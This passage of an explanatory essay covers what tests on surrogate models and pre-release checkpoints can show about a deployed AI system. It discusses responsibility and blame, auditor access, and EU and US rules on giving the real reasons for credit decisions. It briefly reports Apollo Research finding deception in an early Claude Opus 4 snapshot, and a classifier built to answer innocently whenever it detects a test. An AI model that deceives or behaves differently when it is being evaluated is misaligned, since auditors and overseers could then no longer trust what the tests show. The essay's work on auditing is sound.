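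Cox and Bunzel report no tests of their proposal. A very dissimilar stand-in might share hardly any failures with the deployed system. Their similarity score also requires access to the target's internals. In language models, similar internals may not mean shared failures, just as similar attention patterns did not mean shared reasons.

### Checkpoints tested before release

Outside testers often receive an early *checkpoint* or *snapshot*, a copy of the model's weights saved during training. Fortune (2025) reported in May that Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, had advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said further training had largely resolved the problems in earlier versions. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticised the company for not hiring Apollo again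 to test the final model.

Apollo's finding was good evidence about the snapshot and a good reason to test the final model for the same behaviour, but it could not show that the final model behaved that way. Anthropic's assurance would have been stronger if Apollo had repeated its own tests on the final model. For a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the UK AI Security Institute also tested an early snapshot. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), outside testers gave Anthropic summaries of their findings so that it could try to reproduce them and compare the snapshots with the final versions.

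A checkpoint may also lack the product's filters. In April 2026, SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had eight days to test two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filters turned off. The newer checkpoint refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4 did, but GPT-5.4's figure was measured with its filters on. SecureBio therefore drew no clear conclusion about refusals in the released product. Turning the filters off made more sense for measuring what the model knew about biology, because a filter could have hidden that knowledge.

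Some developers now separate these questions by testing more than one version. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, received both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol for its evaluation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights and different safeguards. It uses Mythos to assess the model's underlying abilities and Fable to assess what the general public gets, and it specifies which one each test used.

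Testing only the final model can also be a mistake. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that companies use models internally long before release. Its example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which arose much earlier in development than a final-checkpoint test would take place. For claims about such incidents, the released model is a stand-in for the early checkpoint.

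annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that companies file a short fingerprint of each checkpoint's weights with an auditor and wait a fixed number of days before using it internally for anything but safety tests. A matching fingerprint would show that the company is using exactly the weights it filed. It wouldn't help if the company had trained the model further, because even a tiny change to the weights gives a different fingerprint. The company would then have to run the same inputs on both checkpoints and count the failures they share, as well as the failures that only the newer one has.

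## When blame drawn from a surrogate is warranted

People often blame whoever runs a deployed system for a fault found on a surrogate. Suppose the auditor in the mortgage example fits a new formula to the lender's decisions, and it gives heavy weight to the applicant's postcode. A newspaper then reports that the lender turned down a particular applicant in March because of where the applicant lives, and that the lender's managers are to blame. The postcode could have caused the denial even if the managers had no way of knowing it. The managers could also have been reckless in approving a model that played no part in this denial.

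### Cause, responsibility and blame

The simplest test of a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use an election to show where this test fails. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes counts as a cause, because switching any one of them changes the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, switching one vote doesn't change the result, so the test implies that nobody's vote caused the victory.

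The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more permissive definition in *Causes and Explanations*, which Halpern later revised. As Chockler and Halpern restate the original, X is a cause of an outcome under three conditions:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. Under some change to other facts, the outcome depends on X. With X in place, the outcome must still occur under that change, even if steps between X and the outcome go back to what they really were.
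3. X includes nothing unnecessary. If someone sneezes while throwing a rock through a window, the cause is the throw alone.

For any voter in the 11–0 election, if five others had switched, the result would have been 6–5 and that voter's vote would have been decisive, so all 11 votes are causes.

Chockler and Halpern define a cause's *degree of responsibility* as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that must change for the outcome to depend on that cause.

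| Result | Other votes that must switch first | Responsibility of each winning vote |
|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 |
| 8–3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |

These numbers aren't shares of a total, as Shapley values are. In the 6–5 election, six voters each have a responsibility of 1.

Chockler and Halpern define *blame* as the responsibility a person should have expected before acting, averaged over the situations the person thought possible. In one example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and nobody knows which. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if each thought all ten were equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

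Suppose a manager at the lender approved the scoring model believing there was a 4% chance that postcode alone would decide a denial like the one in March, and a 10% chance that postcode would be one of two reasons, each sufficient by itself. Postcode's responsibility is 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, so the manager's degree of blame is 0.04 × 1 + 0.10 × 1/2 = 0.09. But if a routine test would have shown that postcode alone decided such cases, the degree of blame based on what the manager *should* have known is 1. Chockler and Halpern make the same point about a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing its documented side effects, and they note that lawyers argue over which state of knowledge counts.

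Their definition leaves out intentions and the alternatives a person had, and they accept that moral judgement needs both. A high degree of blame is therefore a reason to ask whether someone acted wrongly, but it doesn't establish that they did.

### The right outcome from the wrong cause

Another of their examples shows why a surrogate is risky evidence of a cause. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

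A simple model of the event has one rule, that the bottle breaks if either of them throws. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, both throws are causes in this model. A more detailed model also records whose rock hits the bottle. In that model, Billy's throw is not a cause, because his rock never hit anything.

The two models predict the same result for all four combinations of throws. An investigator who used the simple model as a surrogate and checked only that it correctly predicted whether the bottle broke would find perfect fidelity and wrongly blame Billy.

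Suzy's responsibility depends on the model too. It is 1/2 in the simple model. In the detailed model it is 1, or 1/2 if the investigator excludes worlds where Billy's accurate throw misses. Anyone who gives a number for responsibility should therefore say which model they used.

### Four premises

The argument from a surrogate to blame needs four premises, where C is the supposed cause:

1. The surrogate's result is due to C.
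2. The deployed system has a counterpart of C.
3. That counterpart made the difference in the event at issue.
4. Someone could have known this and acted on it.

In the newspaper's case, C is the applicant's postcode. The auditor can support the first premise by changing only the postcode in the formula, then repeating the test on other surrogates that fit the decisions equally well. If postcode affects the output of some surrogates but not others, its weight in the first formula may reflect only the auditor's choice of formula.

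Documentation, a list of inputs or the source code can support the second premise. COMPAS takes no race input, so the counterpart of the race variable in ProPublica's regression would have to be another answer that correlates with race. The counterpart may also be in a different layer of the system. For example, the lender's scoring model might ignore postcodes while a human underwriter rejects applications from certain areas.

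The third premise can be false even if the lender routinely uses postcodes, because this applicant might have been denied for another reason. The best evidence is a rerun of the applicant's file on the system as it was in March, with only the postcode changed. An approval would support the newspaper. Another denial would not fully clear the lender, because the postcode and a missed payment might each have been enough for a denial, and changing only one would then leave the result the same, as changing one vote would in the 11–0 election. In 70 simulated payment losses with two such faults, Sharma identified the cause every time by searching for the smallest set of faults that removed the loss when repaired together. If an agent's behavior varies from run to run, testing each combination would take many reruns.

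Evidence for the fourth premise includes internal test results, complaints, published research and what other firms routinely check. The premise fails if no reasonable test at the time would have found the problem, or if the accused had no power to fix it, as when a lender has to use a program someone else wrote.

A surrogate can help establish this premise for later events. Once the auditor sends the finding to the lender, the managers know of a possible fault that they can easily test for. If they ignore it and the fault turns out to be real, they are more to blame for denials after that date, even if nobody learns why the March applicant was turned down.

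An argument that depends on four premises can be weak even if each premise is fairly secure. If each has a 90% probability given that the earlier ones are true, the probability that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. At 80% each, it is about 41%.

### Which check each claim needs

| Claim | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The lender denies 40% of applicants from this postcode | Count the deployed system's decisions on a random sample of real cases |
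| Input influence | Postcode affects decisions | Change only the postcode, in many realistic applications to the live system |
| Mechanism | The scoring model causes this, and the underwriters don't | Change or bypass that component in the deployed system, or compare its separate output with the final decision |
| Fault in a past event | Postcode led to the March denial, and the managers should have prevented it | Rerun the recorded case on the same version with that one change, and establish what the managers knew or should have known |

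A surrogate is useful for deciding which changes to try on the live system. Suppose it suggests that applicants from one postcode are treated worse, and the auditor submits 200 pairs of applications that differ only in postcode. The lender gives different answers for 16 pairs, denying only the applicant from the suspect postcode in 14 and only the other applicant in two. If postcode had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 240 tests. The denial rate is 6 percentage points higher for the suspect postcode, give or take about 4.

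The auditor should also submit some pairs of identical applications, because a few of the 16 differences might have arisen without any change to the application. The applications also have to look real, because a classifier can be built to give innocent answers whenever it detects a test, as Slack and colleagues showed.

A positive result would establish influence on current decisions. It wouldn't show which component is responsible or what happened in March.

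### Agreement among unlike surrogates

An auditor who can't query a lender's live system may build several surrogates and see whether they agree. Suppose each of three surrogates blames postcode 80% of the time if the lender uses it and 20% of the time if it doesn't. If their errors are independent, all three blaming postcode is 0.8³/0.2³ = 64 times as likely when the lender uses it as when it doesn't.

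Now suppose half of that 20% comes from a gap in the records that affects all three surrogates, such as missing credit scores that postcode stands in for. Blame will then fall wrongly on postcode in all three at least 10% of the time, and the ratio drops from 64 to about 5. Adding more surrogates fitted to the same records can't reduce that 10%.

The researchers in the COMPAS dispute used different methods on the same incomplete records. When records are incomplete, adding the missing data helps more than changing the method, as adding credit scores did in Bhutta and colleagues' mortgage study.

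Even restored copies of the same run can share an error, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp found.

### Error rates and version records

Anyone who blames a system should report how often their method finds a fault where there is none, which requires testing it on systems whose faults are known. In Liu and Yang's stroke experiment, GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 96% of its audits of flawed models, but it also reported at least one problem in 88% of its audits of clean ones.

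Suppose one system in ten has a serious flaw, and a regulator treats any reported problem as grounds for an accusation. Out of 100 systems, the regulator would accuse about 10 that are flawed and 79 that are not. Despite the high detection rate, only 11% of the accused systems would have a serious flaw, barely more than the 10% expected from accusing systems at random.

For a claim about a past event, investigators also need a record of the exact version of the deployed system. The record should cover every layer, from a fingerprint of the weights to the rules the lender's underwriters were following. An outsider can usually record only the date, the access point and the advertised model name.

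Without such a record, the live system is itself only a surrogate for the earlier one. A test of the lender's system in June is evidence about how it worked in March only if nothing relevant changed in between, and usually only the lender can establish that.

### Who has to prove it?

People disagree about what should happen when a system's owner refuses the access these checks need. One side holds that accusers must show that the *deployed* system does what they allege. Many surrogates fit equally well, so a hostile analyst can pick an incriminating one, just as a dishonest company can pick a flattering one. An owner who had to rebut every incriminating surrogate would face endless accusations, and each rebuttal might reveal something to competitors.

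On this view, the accuser should at least query the real system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits need black-box access, the ability to submit inputs and see outputs, because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited. The paper goes too far in calling the results of such audits "guaranteed to be faithful" to behaviour in practice, since they describe only the access point the auditor queried, on the day of the test.

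The other side argues that an owner who withholds access should have to respond to evidence from a reasonable surrogate. The owner has the logs and the old versions, and can run the decisive test, often within hours. If accusers lose whenever they lack the results of that test, owners can protect themselves by withholding access.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) strengthens this argument by showing how much an auditor can miss even when able to query the system. A system has too many possible inputs to test them all. Queries don't let the auditor study a filter separately from the model behind it, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs without fixing the flaw. The paper recommends *white-box* access, in which auditors can examine and modify the model's internals, and *outside-the-box* access to materials such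 as training data, documentation and the company's own test results. Documentation and test results bear directly on the fourth premise, because they can show what a developer knew and how it responded.

In one of their examples, an auditor wants to rule out that a model flatters users by changing its answers when they say they are liberal or conservative. By querying the model, the auditor can only show that it didn't do this in the conversations tested. It would be stronger evidence if nobody could tell a user's stated politics from the values computed inside the model. The strength of that evidence would depend on how hard the auditor had looked, since one failed attempt to read the information doesn't prove that it is absent.

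While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, and gave input–output audits as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It is reasonable for questions that concern only outputs, but queries are much less useful for checking claims about a system's mechanism or what its developer knew.

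The usual objection to deeper access is that auditors might leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that other industries already manage this risk:

- **Technical limits.** Auditors can run their analyses through an interface that never lets them copy the weights. In one proposal, they develop their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one.
- **Secure rooms.** Auditors can work at the company's offices, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites.
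- **Legal duties.** Financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements and must avoid conflicts of interest.

They think these measures could reduce the risk to about the level posed by a company's own employees, whom rival companies regularly try to hire. They concede that designing a secure and flexible interface is an unsolved problem, because some results could let an auditor reconstruct the weights. The mock model is a safe surrogate because the conclusion comes from the real model.

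Confidential access also makes a refusal stronger evidence of a fault. Suppose 80% of owners with a faulty system would refuse a test, and 60% of owners with a sound one would also refuse, to protect their secrets. Someone who started with even odds should put the probability of a fault at 57% after a refusal. If owners could show the system to a court in confidence, those with sound systems would have less reason to refuse. If only 10% of them refused, and the rate for faulty systems stayed at 80%, a refusal would raise the probability to 89%.

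A reasonable surrogate can justify requiring the owner to run a specific test or let a neutral party run it. The surrogate should at least match the system on altered inputs as well as past cases, remain stable when refitted, and come with an error rate. A penalty should normally wait for the test result, but an owner who refuses a confidential test has a much weaker claim to the benefit of the doubt.

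### The duty to give the actual reasons in Europe

European law already puts part of this burden on the company. The main authority is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated CK a bad risk. When CK asked for an explanation, the agency supplied a score that implied very good credit and said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information contradicted the assessment the operator had acted on.

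The Court held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles a person in CK's position to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". If the Austrian court confirmed that the two results differed, the agency had to explain why. Under the Court's wording, a company that explains a simplified formula meets its duty only if the formula correctly describes how the real system reached its result.

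The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be intelligible enough. It suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result might suffice. Such an explanation is a counterfactual about the real system, so a regulator could check it by rerunning the case with the changed data. It could still mislead by leaving out other changes that would have had the same effect.

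An expert in the Austrian case had wanted CK to receive the formula and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check the agency's account. The Court instead held that a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. EU law therefore overrides an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. Cryptographic proofs such as ExpProof might one day let the customer check which model the company explained without seeing the model.

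When an organisation uses a high-risk AI system in a decision that significantly harms someone, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets that person demand that the organisation clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include most credit scoring of individuals. Unlike the GDPR right, this right also covers decisions that a person makes with a system's help, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Under the Act as adopted, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. Whether someone can rely on Article 86 for a particular decision therefore depends on the amended timetable.

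### Reasons for denying credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give specific reasons for denying credit. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, those reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

If an applicant passes the automated score and a human underwriter then denies the loan, the interpretation requires the reasons for denial to come from what the underwriter reviewed, even if the score used the same factors. A surrogate fitted only to final decisions can't separate the two stages, so reasons drawn from it could include factors from the stage the applicant passed.

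Lenders may choose which reasons to give by comparing an applicant's points on each factor with the average for either people who only just passed or all applicants. In the first mortgage example, the denied applicant scored lower than a barely approved applicant only on debt, but lower than the average applicant on both debt and income. If the barely approved applicant was typical of those who only just passed, the first method gives debt as the only reason, while the second gives debt and then income. Both answers are lawful and describe the formula accurately.

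The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) told lenders that a model's complexity was no excuse for failing to give accurate reasons. An endnote added that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate those approximations, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

The CFPB withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, along with a 2023 circular on the same notices, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. In a notice quoted in PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, the bureau described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final" but told staff not to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. The Act, Regulation B's duty to give reasons and the official interpretation remain in force. A lender that takes its reasons from an inaccurate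 surrogate can therefore still break the law, although the explicit instruction to validate the surrogate no longer applies.

The bureau changed other parts of Regulation B from 21 July 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the new rule removes the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because it harmed one group more than others. The other two changes concern discouraging applicants and special credit programmes. Someone who accuses a lender under Regulation B can now rely less on a gap in outcomes alone, so evidence of the lender's actual reasons matters more. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued over the changes in October.

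Colorado will require more from 1 January 2027. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or an account, and let them correct mistakes. A customer could then see whether the bank's system had received a postcode, which is relevant to the second premise. The customer would still need a test or an explanation to learn whether the postcode had affected the decision.
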